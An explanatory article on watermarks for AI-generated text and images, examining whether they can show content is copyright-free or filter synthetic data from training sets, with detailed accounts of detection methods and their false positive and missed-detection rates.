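# Whether watermarks on AI output can show that content is free of copyright and help prevent model collapse

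## The two proposals and the background they need

A provenance watermark is a hidden pattern that a detector can find in text, images or sound made by an AI model. It is added while the model generates the output. Google has watermarked the text of its Gemini assistant since 2024, and since 2 August 2026 the European Union's AI Act has required companies that offer generative AI to mark their systems' output in a machine-readable form. By that date, about 190 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Microsoft, had signed the voluntary code of practice that accompanies this requirement (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, *Watermarks Without Verification*, 2026).

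The lawmakers were thinking of deception, such as fraud, impersonation and misinformation. Some people hope the same marks can also show that content is free of copyright, and others want to use them to keep AI output out of the data used to train later models.

Under the copyright proposal, detecting a watermark in a text would mean that a machine wrote it. Since copyright generally requires a human author, no one would own the text and anyone could copy it. Under the training-data proposal, detecting a watermark on a web page would mean that the page is synthetic. The developer would remove it from the training data, and the next model, trained on the remaining pages, would not degrade.

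Content is copyright-free when no one holds copyright in any part of it, so anyone may copy it without permission. A machine-written article that includes one paragraph by a journalist is not copyright-free, and neither is an image that reproduces a living artist's drawing.

Model collapse is the loss of quality or variety when successive generations of models are trained on the output of earlier ones. In *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025) describe successive models that drift towards typical output and lose rare content, and say this may happen slowly.

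### How a model writes, and where the mark goes

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a fragment of a word from a fixed vocabulary, usually of 50,000 entries or more. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary, based on the prompt and the text so far. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

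Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". "Overcast" or "grey" would fit next but "sugary" would not, and the model chooses at random among the words that fit.

A text watermark changes where the chance comes from. In place of an arbitrary random number, the software computes one from a secret number, called the key, and the last few words of the text. The result reads like any other output. But someone who holds the key can go back over the words, recompute the numbers and see whether the choices agree with them more often than luck would allow. Anthropic compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi. Nobody at the table would feel a difference, yet a person with a record of the moves and a table of pi could work out later what had happened. (Some schemes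 go further and raise the odds of the tokens that the key favours, which strengthens the mark and shifts the wording a little.)

A text watermark works only where the model has a real choice of words. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only one word is right, so the key can't affect the choice. Researchers call the amount of choice entropy. In *Detecting AI fingerprints*, a guide for the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, Srinivasan (2024) ranks a children's story as easy to mark, computer code as harder, and a recital of the Declaration of Independence as impossible. Length matters for the same reason, since a single sentence has too few choices to distinguish a pattern from chance. Images leave much more room for a watermark because software can arrange pixels in ways people can't see.

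### Signed notes and guesses from style

Content Credentials are different from watermarks, though companies often announce the two together. They follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Each is a signed note in a file's metadata, the information stored alongside the picture or text. The signature lets anyone check who issued the note, which can hold far more information than a watermark, such as how someone edited the file. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, resizing, changes of file format and screenshots among the things that destroy the note, so the company now puts both a C2PA note and Google's SynthID watermark into its images. When someone copies a paragraph out of a chat window, any such note is lost, but a watermark remains because it is in the words themselves.

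Programs such as Pangram and GPTZero guess from style, without a key or a note. They can learn to spot phrases that AI models overuse (Anthropic gives the word "quietly" as an example). This works on the output of any model, including models whose developers never marked anything. But developers train their models to produce text that resembles human writing, which works against detection, as Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) point out in *From Forensics to Ecosystems*. A watermark, by contrast, depends on the developer's help. When Srinivasan surveyed the style-based tools in January 2024, they were mistaking short texts, texts in languages other than English and even the US Constitution for machine output, and OpenAI had withdrawn its own tool. Srinivasan expected detection to get harder as models improved.

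A developer could also store everything its models write and search those records for a match, but keeping every user's output indefinitely is a lot to require just to label content.

### Two ways of being wrong

A watermark detector computes a score, and whoever runs it picks the threshold above which content counts as marked. The detection rate is the share of marked content that the detector recognises. The false positive rate is the share of unmarked content that it wrongly reports as marked. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, so the detector wrongly flags less unmarked content but misses more marked content.

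In *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) had a small open model write about 500 watermarked passages of 200 tokens each. They set the detection threshold so that an unmarked text would cross it by chance about 3 times in 100,000. The detector recognised 98.4 per cent of the marked passages, and most of those it missed had little entropy. The false-positive rate was calculated from the statistics of the test, not from a count of real mistakes. Style-based tools can't calculate such a rate, because no one knows in advance how often a person will happen to write like a machine.

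Whether a false-alarm rate of three in 100,000 is negligible depends on the use. Over a billion unmarked pages written by people, it produces 30,000 false alarms. A developer assembling training data could discard those pages without a noticeable loss. Under the copyright proposal, however, a reader who trusted the detector would copy them as though they had no owner, when every one of them does. Missed marks matter more to the developer. If the detector overlooks a mark, a would-be copier only goes without a text that was free to take, whereas the developer trains on material it wanted to avoid. A copyright detector would therefore need a high threshold, and a training-data filter could use a much lower one.

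Neither rate measures how much machine-written text was never marked. A detector can recognise every marked passage it is given and still find only a small part of the machine-written text in circulation.

### Who wants these uses, and who doubts them

The idea of using watermarks to protect training data predates ChatGPT. In *The Ethical Need for Watermarks in Machine-Generated Language*, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2022) argued for watermarks on ethical grounds, so that people could still tell machine text from human text. They mentioned training data in one sentence, noting that large collections of human writing become much harder to build once machine text fills the web. They also reviewed a 2011 technique by Venugopal, Uszkoreit and colleagues for watermarking machine translation output.

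Kirchenbauer and colleagues wrote more bluntly a few months later that synthetic text is often worse than human text, and that developers must detect and exclude it before training. Srinivasan listed clean training data last among many motives for watermarking, after concerns about scams, harassment and school essays. *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks* (2024) places the training data concern under "information pollution".

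All of these writers treated filtering AI text out of training data as a side benefit of watermarking. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, made it a main reason to watermark. At the time only Google had a text watermark in service, and they blamed the lack of others on incentives: a company that marks its text risks losing users to one that does not, a public detector invites attack, editing removes the marks, and an "AI-generated" label is unfair to a person who put real work into the text. Most of these problems go away if a developer uses its marks only to keep its own models' writing out of its own training data, because no one outside needs the detector and no user gets a label. Even editing matters less, they argue, because text that a person has reworked may be better training material anyway. This last point is a sensible conjecture. The drawback is that such a filter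 catches only the developer's own output, not its competitors'. Since August 2026 the law has also supplied an incentive to watermark that was missing when they wrote.

*Watermarking considered overrated?*, a 2023 discussion on the forum LessWrong, raised several objections to watermarking. The opening post argued that people mostly want to know whether the supposed author stands behind a text, which a digital signature can show. It also argued that anyone with access to a model's internals can get around the watermark, so effective watermarking would mean keeping those internals from safety researchers. Another participant considered watermarking hopeless because developers want models to write as people do, and anyone who doesn't want the watermark can have an open model reword the text.

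That objection is strong when the goal is to catch students who cheat, but weaker when the goal is to filter training data. Most people who post machine-written text have no reason to remove the watermark first, and the filter only has to catch most of the text. One commenter in the same thread called filtering the overlooked benefit of watermarks, but for a reason other than model collapse. The commenter worried that a model that learns to predict the writing of other AIs might one day imitate a dangerous one.

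The copyright proposal is harder to trace to one author. By December 2023 the American law firm Cravath (2023) was telling lawyers that text watermarks bear on registering a copyright. In Europe the concern was copyfraud, a false claim to own something that no one owns. People who suspect that copyright does not protect machine output have a motive to hide its origin, so some scholars proposed a duty to mark unprotected output. The AI Act seemed to have created that duty by accident. A post on a legal blog, Wolters Kluwer's *Can copyright law benefit from the marking requirement of the AI Act?*, considers whether copyright law can rely on the Act's marks and largely concludes that it cannot. The Act requires marks on synthetic text, images, audio and video in general, but exempts output where the AI only helped with standard editing or did not substantially alter the user's input. Its purpose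 is to prevent deception, so its exemptions need not match the limits of copyright protection, which depends on whether a person contributed enough to count as an author.

*Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies on July 21, 2023* (2024), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, draws the opposite conclusion from watermarks. Digital watermarks have long been used to identify a copyrighted work and its owner, and American law forbids removing them without the owner's consent. The comment suggests that if AI companies must now mark what their models produce, they could argue that they should own the copyright by default, and it sees some merit in that outcome. It concedes that this argument works only if AI output can be copyrighted at all. Because a watermark can be used to argue both that no one owns the output and that the company does, it cannot settle the question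 by itself. Anthropic writes that its own watermark has no bearing on ownership or authorship.

### Where the chains can break

Whether a text carries a watermark depends on which model wrote it, when, and with what settings. Anthropic warns in *How Claude marks AI-generated content* that several older Claude models may not mark their text reliably if a customer changes the settings that control the random draw. Anyone can download an open model and run it themselves, and they may only have to delete a few lines of code to turn off the watermark.

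Each company's key detects only that company's watermarks, so a negative result from one detector doesn't rule out other companies' models. A detector can also accept a forged watermark on content that the marked model did not write. Susser and colleagues note that the makers of traditional watermarks worried about forgery, while the makers of AI watermarks worry about removal. The copyright proposal makes forgery a concern again, because adding a watermark to someone else's novel would make the novel look free of copyright.

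Even a genuine watermark does not show that content is free of copyright. A novel translated by Claude carries the mark because Claude chose every word of the translation, but a person wrote the original. The blog post on the AI Act gives the example of a photograph that someone uses an AI tool to change from day to night. That edit may be enough to require a mark, but it is unlikely to end the photograph's copyright. Using watermarks to filter training data raises a similar problem, because a filter would remove the translated novel along with the spam. It is also an open question whether a model trained on the remaining data would be better than one trained on everything.

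## How a watermark is put into text and images and read back

How software adds a watermark to a text or image affects what a detector can establish about it. Early text watermarks altered finished text, for instance by replacing words with synonyms, and anyone could destroy the watermark by replacing the words again. The methods AI companies now use add the watermark while the model is writing, when it randomly picks the next token.

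The model's probabilities for that draw come from raw scores, one for each token in its vocabulary. Separate software, the sampler, then picks the token. Watermarking changes only the sampler or the scores that reach it. Raschka, in *How Claude’s Text Watermarking Works*, points out that a company can therefore mark the output of an existing model without retraining it.

The numbers that influence the choice of the next token are computed from the key and the last few tokens (four, in Raschka's account of Claude). The same inputs always give the same numbers, so a detector with the key can recompute them from the text. In the basic versions, it needs neither the prompt nor the model. The methods differ in how the sampler uses the numbers.

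### The green list

The method of Kirchenbauer and colleagues uses the key and the preceding token to split the vocabulary at each step into a green list, which holds a share γ (gamma) of the tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest. Because the lists change with the preceding token, "overcast" may be green after "and" but red after "is".

In the simplest version, the sampler can pick only green tokens. If the green and red lists are the same size, 16 tokens are enough to detect the watermark, because 16 green tokens in a row occur by chance only about once in 65,000 attempts. But banning red tokens damages the text wherever only one word fits. After "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy", the next word should be "dog", but "dog" is red half the time.

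The practical version adds a bonus, δ (delta), to the raw score of every green token. Probabilities depend exponentially on these scores, so a bonus of 2 multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by about 7.4. If "overcast" (green) and "grey" (red) each start at 50 per cent, the bonus raises "overcast" to 88 per cent. If "dog" (red) starts at 99 per cent and a green rival at 1 per cent, the rival rises to only about 7 per cent, and the sampler still picks "dog" about 93 times in 100.

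To read the mark, the detector counts the green tokens, G, among the T tokens of the text and computes

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The top of the fraction is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would give, and the bottom is the usual size of chance variation. If a text has 200 tokens and the green list holds a quarter of the vocabulary, chance gives 50 green tokens, give or take about 6. If the detector counts 90, then z is 40 divided by 6.12, or about 6.5, which an unmarked text would reach by chance less than once in a billion tries. The threshold of z = 4 that Kirchenbauer and colleagues used requires only 75 green tokens. More than half the tokens are red even in the text with 90 green ones, so the detector relies on the total count rather than on any single token.

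### The Gumbel method

In 2022 Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, proposed a rule that, unlike the green-list bonus, does not change the model's probabilities. For each possible next token, the key and the preceding tokens determine a number R between 0 and 1. The sampler picks the token with the largest R^(1/p), where p is the model's probability for that token.

If "overcast" and "grey" each have a probability of 0.5, the exponent is 2 for both. If the key gives 0.6 to "overcast" and 0.9 to "grey", the values are 0.36 and 0.81, so "grey" wins. If "dog" has a probability of 0.99 and a rival has 0.01, the exponents are about 1 and 100. Even if the key gives 0.3 to "dog" and 0.9 to the rival, the values are about 0.3 and 0.00003, so "dog" wins.

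*TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, describes this rule as a race. Each token runs down a lane of random length at a speed equal to its probability, and the first to finish becomes the next token in the text. The lane lengths follow an exponential distribution, which makes each token's chance of winning exactly equal to its probability. Over all possible keys, each token therefore comes up as often as it would without a watermark.

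The detector recomputes R for each token in the text and adds up −ln(1 − R). Unmarked text is written without the key, so its R values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each token adds 1 on average. In marked text, the chosen tokens tend to have high R values. An even choice between two words adds 1.5 on average, while the near-certain "dog" adds only about 1.05. So 200 tokens with an even two-way choice at every step would score around 300, against 200 for unmarked text, give or take 14. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) gives a general rule: the expected surplus over unmarked text is at least 0.64 times the total entropy of the text.

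The drawback is that the key and the preceding tokens now determine every token. Repeating a prompt gives the same answer, and a text that returns to the same few words can get stuck in a loop. Meta's TextSeal restored variety by choosing randomly between two keys at each step. Its detector has no record of which key was used, so it has to average the scores from both, which halves the signal but reduces the noise only by a factor of 1.4. TextSeal2 instead merges the two keys' numbers into one and mixes in fresh randomness, so the detector can score every token against the merged number.

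### The tournament

SynthID-Text, the Google DeepMind method that Anthropic adapted for Claude, keeps some ordinary randomness by running a contest between candidate words. *Claude now watermarks its text*, a post on Blopig, the blog of an Oxford protein informatics research group, explains the process step by step.

The sampler chooses each token by comparing candidates in rounds. It first draws the candidates at the model's normal probabilities, allowing repeats. One round requires two candidates, two rounds require four, and four rounds require sixteen. For each round, the key and the preceding tokens determine a 0 or a 1 for every token in the vocabulary. The candidates are compared in pairs, and a candidate with a 1 advances over one with a 0. Ties are broken at random. The winners are then paired again using the next round's bits, until the one remaining candidate becomes the next token.

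Suppose "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely and there is one round, in which "overcast" has a 1 and "grey" has a 0. "Grey" wins only if both candidates are "grey", which happens a quarter of the time, so "overcast" wins 75 per cent of the time. Another key can swap the bits and give "grey" the 75 per cent, so each word still wins half the time when averaged over keys. A word with a probability of 94 per cent makes up nearly all the candidates, so it usually wins whatever its bits are.

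The number of candidates doubles with every round, so software that uses many rounds doesn't draw them one by one. Google describes its released version as a logits processor, a program that adjusts the model's raw scores before the draw.

The detector looks up the bits for each word in the text and averages them over all positions and rounds. In unmarked text each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the average should be about one half. Its standard deviation is √(1/(4mn)) for m rounds and n tokens. For 200 tokens and four rounds that is about 0.018, so an average of 0.57 is about four standard deviations above one half. For 800 tokens the same average is about eight standard deviations above, so longer passages give more reliable results. Google's detector uses a weighted average. According to Blopig, Anthropic has not published the settings it chose.

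### The entropy budget

Under any of these rules, someone who holds the key can predict the next word better than someone who doesn't, because the watermark removes some of the entropy (randomness) from the model's choice. OpenAI's textGrain, released in October 2026, sets a budget β (beta) in advance, which is the fraction of the entropy that the key may remove at each step.

Fan (樊, 2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, reports a simplified example that Li Xiang, the first author of OpenAI's technical paper on the method, gave to a Chinese science newspaper. A model completing "The weather today is very" is equally likely to produce "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70 per cent, and the other half lower it to 30 per cent. Averaged over all keys, the two words remain equally likely. An even choice has one bit of entropy and a 70/30 choice has 0.88, so in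 this example the key removes about 12 per cent of the entropy.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, give the full procedure. The key and the preceding tokens determine how the vocabulary is divided into blocks, and which random scores fill a table with one row for each block and several columns. An optimisation then spreads each block's probability over the columns, putting as much as it can on high scores while preserving each block's original total and keeping the link between blocks and columns within the entropy budget. The sampler takes one column, draws a block using that column's odds, and draws a token within the block using the model's own relative odds. The detector looks up the score of each word's block in the table, converts it to a number between 0 and 1, and adds these numbers up with the same formula as the Gumbel method.

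The table compares the methods on one even choice between two words, where the key favours one of them.

| Method | Odds under one key | Share of the entropy removed | Average score per token (or bit) in unmarked text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, bonus of 2 | 88 to 12 | 47% | γ, the green share |
| Gumbel | 100 to 0 | 100% | 1 |
| SynthID-Text, one round | 75 to 25 | 19% | 0.5 |
| textGrain, Li's example | 70 to 30 | 12% | 1 |

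More rounds or a larger budget would push the figures in the last two rows further. A low figure gives users more varied answers but weakens the watermark. The TextSeal2 paper proves that no method that preserves the model's probabilities can yield more evidence per token than the entropy it removes.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee found that textGrain has a further weakness in very predictable text, such as a thousand tokens that each have only about a 1 per cent chance of being anything but the obvious word. As such texts get longer and that chance shrinks in step, a good test can always find a Gumbel mark, but no test can find a textGrain mark, even in unedited text. They trace the weakness to the small fixed number of columns in the table, since another method with the same budget did not have it. Their result concerns the mathematical limit of long texts, and OpenAI's system may do better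 at everyday lengths.

### Distorting and non-distorting marks

Researchers call a watermark distorting if, averaged over all keys, it changes how often the model chooses a word. The green list is distorting because its bonus raises the probability of an unlikely rival to "dog" more when the rival is green than it lowers it when the rival is red. The Gumbel method and textGrain are non-distorting. SynthID-Text has a non-distorting version and a stronger version that makes the text somewhat less varied.

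The guarantee is an average over all keys, but it can hold even when a company uses only one, because the numbers also depend on the preceding tokens. Each new run of tokens behaves like a new key, and the nudges cancel out. The guarantee fails when the same run comes back, as often happens in code and in long chains of reasoning, because the sampler then repeats the same nudge. SynthID-Text can avoid this by sampling at random without the nudge whenever a run of tokens recurs. Repetition also misleads detectors. A table or a list of references written by people can repeat the same tokens many times, and a detector that treats each repeat as fresh evidence can count one chance match dozens of times. The detectors in the TextSeal papers count each combination of tokens once. Blopig asks whether Anthropic does the same, and what its false positive rate is on real scientific papers.

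Tests on readers support the claim that non-distorting watermarks do not affect quality. Google DeepMind gave some Gemini users watermarked answers, and Anthropic reports that their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not differ significantly from those of other users. Meta's researchers tested TextSeal with 6,000 side-by-side comparisons in five languages, and the raters also saw no difference in quality.

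### Why exact text carries a weak mark

All four methods depend on entropy, and computer code has little of it. Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025), in *HeavyWater and SimplexWater*, describe the next tokens in coding as nearly deterministic, and Anthropic expects Claude's mark to appear mostly in the comments beside the code, where the wording can vary. A distorting method can force a mark into code, but it may break the program. *A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models* (2024) describes a variant of the green list that applies the bonus only where the entropy is high enough.

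Proofreading shows the same effect in ordinary prose. When someone asks a model to correct the commas in an essay, the model writes out the whole essay again but has almost no choice over the words. Suppose the essay has 1,000 tokens and the model chooses between two equally good options at 20 of them. Under the Gumbel method, those choices add about 10 to the score, which typically varies by about 32 by chance, so the detector finds no mark. If the person instead asks for a translation of the same length, one token in three might offer an even choice between two words. Those choices would add about 167 to the score, more than five times the chance variation, and the detector would find the mark with high confidence.

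A person wrote the original in both cases, and the only difference was how freely the model could choose the words. Fan reports that OpenAI's system marks any text that passes through the model, even if a user asked only for help with a sentence or two, so detection depends on how many word choices were left to the model.

The detection score depends on how long the marked passage is and how much unmarked text surrounds it. A passage of 200 marked tokens with an even choice at every step scores seven standard deviations above chance by itself. Inside a human essay of 2,000 tokens, the same passage raises the total by only about two, because the other 1,800 tokens add noise but no signal. TextSeal therefore searches a document for stretches that score high by themselves. This can show roughly where in an essay the machine-written paragraph sits, which helps anyone who wants to treat the parts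 differently. TextSeal also uses a small model to estimate the entropy at each position and gives predictable tokens less weight.

Each edit damages only part of the watermark. With a four-token window, replacing one token spoils its score and the scores of the next four, because the detector recomputes the numbers for those four from windows that contain the replacement. Later scores are unaffected. Another method takes the numbers from a long fixed sequence instead of the preceding tokens, to make the watermark more robust to edits.

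Some of the model's own words may also lack the mark. Companies often save time with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. When the large model rejects a drafted token, it draws a replacement at altered probabilities. Earlier watermarks either left these replacements unmarked or marked them with a different key. In the TextSeal2 experiments, replacements made up about a third of the text. TextSeal2 marks them too, by continuing the first race among the losing tokens from where they stopped.

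### Marks in images

A small image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 colour values, so it has much more room for a mark than a page of text. Many image generators start from a grid of random noise and remove the noise in steps, guided by the prompt, until they have a compressed version of the picture. A network called the decoder then expands it into pixels. A company can place the mark at several points in this process.

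Stable Signature, which researchers at Meta and the French institute Inria published in 2023, puts the mark in the image model's decoder. The researchers first train two networks together, one that hides a string of bits in a picture and one, the extractor, that reads the bits back even after someone has cropped or compressed the picture. They then set the first network aside and retrain the decoder slightly, until the extractor reads the same 48-bit string from every picture the decoder makes. To test a picture, they count how many of its extracted bits match that string. An unmarked picture matches about 24 of the 48 by chance. If each bit were equally likely to match or not, independently of the others, it would match 41 or more about three times in ten million. Bits from ordinary pictures don't quite meet that condition, so the researchers had to correct for this. Because the mark is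 in the model's parameters, someone who downloads the model can't switch it off by deleting a line of code, though they can retrain or replace the decoder.

Tree-Ring, from University of Maryland researchers in the same year, puts the mark in the starting noise. The software converts the noise into a map of its frequencies, writes a pattern of concentric rings into the map and converts it back, and the generator then works as usual. To read the mark, the detector runs the process in reverse to estimate the starting noise from the finished picture, then looks for the rings. The designers chose rings because they keep their shape when someone rotates the picture. The detector has to run an image model, whereas the basic text detectors need only the key.

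A company can also mark a picture after it has been generated. One trained network adds faint changes across the pixels, and another detects them. Google's SynthID for images works this way, and OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance* describes the SynthID mark in the company's pictures as a pixel-level signal. The method works with any generator, but it would work equally well on a photograph. The mark's strength also doesn't depend on how much the machine contributed. A text mark is faint if the model chose only a few words, but this kind of image mark can be just as strong on a photograph from which someone used AI to remove a lamp post as on a picture that the model made from a one-line prompt. The image mark is therefore even weaker evidence than a text mark that a machine made the whole work.

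### Content Credentials

Content Credentials, the signed notes described earlier, leave the picture unchanged. The software computes a short fingerprint of the file, writes a statement of where the file came from, and signs both with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone alters the picture or the statement, the check fails.

According to OpenAI's *C2PA in ChatGPT Images*, a note can record the tool that created the file, the date and other details of its history. Anthropic attaches a note to the image files that Claude produces, recording that Claude made or processed them. If every program that handled a file added its own entry, the notes could in principle separate a person's edits from the machine's.

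Because the note is stored beside the picture in the file, resaving the file or taking a screenshot can remove it. Fan points out that the strengths of the two methods are reversed for text files. A document's note stays in place even if someone rewrites every sentence, but it may be lost when the file is converted to another format. A text watermark survives the conversion but not the rewriting.

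### What the detector returns

A watermark detector's score measures how rarely unmarked content would match the key as well as the tested content does. It doesn't give the probability that a machine wrote the text, which also depends on what share of the texts being checked came from the marked model.

A positive result is evidence that a model whose sampler used this key chose some of the words. Blopig calls this a zero-bit watermark because it carries no information beyond its presence, so it doesn't identify the user, the conversation or the version of the model. Some other watermarks carry a message. Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024) note in *SoK*, a survey of the field, that a longer message can identify the particular model. Stable Signature's bit string could be used this way, but it would not identify the person who used the model.

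OpenAI's detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*. Fan notes that OpenAI itself states in its documents that the detector cannot measure the shares of human and machine work, settle copyright or legal responsibility, trace an account, or check whether the content is true. Li explains that the detector can't measure the shares of human and machine work because it compares words with a key and ignores their meaning, so it can't distinguish a text that a model wrote alone from one that a person led and the model polished.

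The detector has no access to the prompt either. One user may spend a week on a detailed outline, reject twenty drafts and keep the best parts of several, while another types "write me a story" and copies the first answer. If the final texts are the same length and the model had equal freedom in wording them, the detector will return about the same score for both.

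## How often detection is wrong

### Marks that go missing

OpenAI published detection figures when it released textGrain in October 2026. Rijo reports them for a threshold that wrongly flags about one unmarked passage in a hundred. The detector found the mark in about 80 per cent of psychology passages of 200 tokens (some 150 words) and in about 95 per cent of passages of 400 tokens. Psychology suits the detector because a writer can make most points about it in several ways. OpenAI describes the rates as "substantially lower" in mathematics, where writers have less choice of wording. When a quarter of the words in a passage changed, detection dropped to 17 per cent.

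Detection drops steeply after a moderate edit because each changed token also spoils the scores of the four after it. If a quarter of the tokens are changed at random, the chance that a token and the four before it all survive is 0.75 to the fifth power, or about 24 per cent. A marked 400-token passage with a 95 per cent chance of detection scores, on average, about four standard deviations above an unmarked one. With only 24 per cent of its scores intact, it averages about one standard deviation above, which is below the detection threshold of 2.3.

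If the person instead rewrites one paragraph in four from scratch and leaves the other three alone, nearly three quarters of the scores survive. The passage stays about three standard deviations above the average for unwatermarked text, and by the same rough arithmetic the detector would still catch about three such passages in four. Spreading the same number of changed words across every sentence damages the watermark far more than replacing a block.

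Rewording and translation mostly remove the mark, according to Rijo. A translation replaces every token, so none of the original pattern can survive. If another company's marked model does the translation, the result may carry that company's mark instead. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, OpenAI calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations" and says that strong results in ideal conditions don't guarantee reliable detection in everyday use.

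These are a company's figures for its own system, and outsiders can't repeat them because they have neither the key nor the detector. They can test the published methods on open models, as Nemecek and colleagues did for SynthID-Text, the method behind the marks in Gemini and Claude. They had Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B answer 500 open-ended questions with and without the mark. For each passage length, they set the threshold so that 1 per cent of unmarked answers were wrongly flagged. At 200 tokens the detector found 39 per cent of each model's marked answers. At 400 tokens it found 59 per cent of Gemma's and 56 per cent of Llama's.

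SynthID-Text did much worse here than textGrain did in OpenAI's tests, but the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. The models and the subject matter differ, and Nemecek and colleagues used a simple detector that averages the scores, whereas Google also distributes a trained detector that may find more. OpenAI says that textGrain matched or beat SynthID in its own comparisons, but gives no figures. *Keyrings and TextOrca*, a December 2026 post from the French AI company Mistral, reports that another method detected 91 to 95 per cent of watermarked text at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent. Nemecek and colleagues say that the available benchmarks differ in passage length, in the edits they test and in the false positive rate they allow, so the methods can't be ranked by comparing their reported detection rates. In all the results, detection improves with length, and most comments,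 reviews and captions on the web are shorter than 150 words.

Detection worked far worse on code than on prose. The two models also solved 364 programming problems, ten times each. To compare the results without depending on a threshold, Nemecek and colleagues measured the chance that a randomly chosen marked text scores higher than an unmarked one. A useless detector gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. For prose, the result was 0.78 on Gemma and 0.82 on Llama. For code, it was 0.55 and 0.57, barely better than chance.

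This is partly because between 25 and 31 per cent of the programs were identical with the mark on and off, as there was no choice for the key to influence. The programs were also short, and fewer than 1 per cent of Gemma's reached 200 tokens. AI agents write much longer software for real projects, which should make detection somewhat easier, though each line would still offer little choice. The mark did little harm to the output. Gemma's programs passed their tests as often with it as without it, and Llama's passed 3.1 percentage points less often. In prose, the mark changed the text no more than rerunning the model with different random numbers did.

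### When 1 per cent is not 1 per cent

All of these detection rates depend on the assumption that the actual false positive rate matches the one the tester set. Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) checked that assumption in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* and found that it often fails.

They studied seven text watermarks, including the green list, the Gumbel method, TextSeal, SynthID-Text and textGrain, and three image watermarks, including Tree-Ring and Stable Signature. For each watermark, they drew 1,000 random keys and ran the detector with every key on collections of unmarked web pages, court opinions, emails, Python code, photographs, chest X-rays and screenshots of web pages, usually 10,000 items each. They aimed for a false positive rate of 1 per cent and called a key bad if it flagged more than 1.5 per cent of a collection. With 10,000 items, a key with a true rate of 1 per cent would exceed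 that threshold by chance less than once in a thousand times.

For most text watermarks, an unmarked text has, in theory, a 1 per cent chance of matching a key *drawn at random*. But a company draws one key and uses it on every text. Dao and colleagues give the example of a scheme in which nine keys out of ten never flag a human text and the tenth flags 10 per cent of them. The average over keys is 1 per cent, but a company that holds the tenth key wrongly flags ten times as many human texts as it expects.

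Real keys varied in the same way, but less. For the green list, the Gumbel method and TextSeal, the average share flagged across all keys was just below 1 per cent on every collection, yet about one key in ten was bad on ordinary web pages, and about one in seven on another set of web text. textGrain did better, with no bad keys on ordinary web pages, but about one in twenty-three of its keys was bad on Python code, and some flagged more than twice the advertised share.

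Some keys wrongly flag human writing more often than others because of common phrases. The green list depends only on the previous token, and "the" precedes a large share of English nouns. If a key happens to put many common nouns on the green list that follows "the", almost every English text gets a few extra green tokens, whoever wrote it. Those extra tokens push human writing towards the detection threshold, so the same key produces more false positives on essays, patents and legal opinions alike.

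A longer window largely fixes this, because any particular run of four tokens is rare. When Dao and colleagues gave a simplified green list a window of four tokens instead of one, the share of bad keys on ordinary web pages fell from 11.8 per cent to zero. On code, which repeats licence notices and templates word for word, 1.6 per cent of keys were still bad. Longer windows protect human writers from false alarms, but they also lose more of the watermark when text is edited. If a quarter of the tokens change at random, about 24 per cent of the scores stay intact with a four-token window, compared with about 56 per cent with a one-token window.

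### Calibrating on the wrong text

A company can also set its threshold by calibration. It runs the detector with its own key on a sample of text known to have no watermark, then sets the threshold so that 1 per cent of the sample crosses it. Because the test uses the company's own key, the threshold accounts for an unlucky key that tends to give unmarked text high scores. Google's trained detector for SynthID-Text depends on calibration because no formula predicts its scores on unmarked text.

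Calibration works as long as later texts resemble the sample. Dao and colleagues calibrated every detector on 10,000 web pages, then tested it on other web pages from the same source, where almost no key was bad. On different material, the trained SynthID detector was badly miscalibrated, as these averages over the 1,000 keys show.

| Unmarked text | Wrongly flagged, aiming for 1% | Wrongly flagged, aiming for 5% |
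|---|---|---|
| Web pages from the same source | 1.1% | 5.1% |
| Wikipedia | 0.4% | 3.7% |
| Scientific papers | 2.0% | 13.0% |
| Online chat logs | 7.7% | 29.6% |
| Company emails | 10.7% | 26.3% |
| European Parliament proceedings | 20.4% | 54.7% |
| Court opinions | 20.8% | 31.9% |
| Python code | 34.1% | 70.0% |

On code, all 1,000 keys were bad, so choosing a different one wouldn't have helped. The fault seems to lie in the trained detector rather than the watermark, because the simple detector, which averages the scores, kept its false-positive rate very close to 1 per cent on every collection, with only a few bad keys. Training makes Google's detector more sensitive, but the gain looks small given the risk. In the same study, the trained detector found every marked passage of 1,000 tokens, and the simple one found 97.8 per cent.

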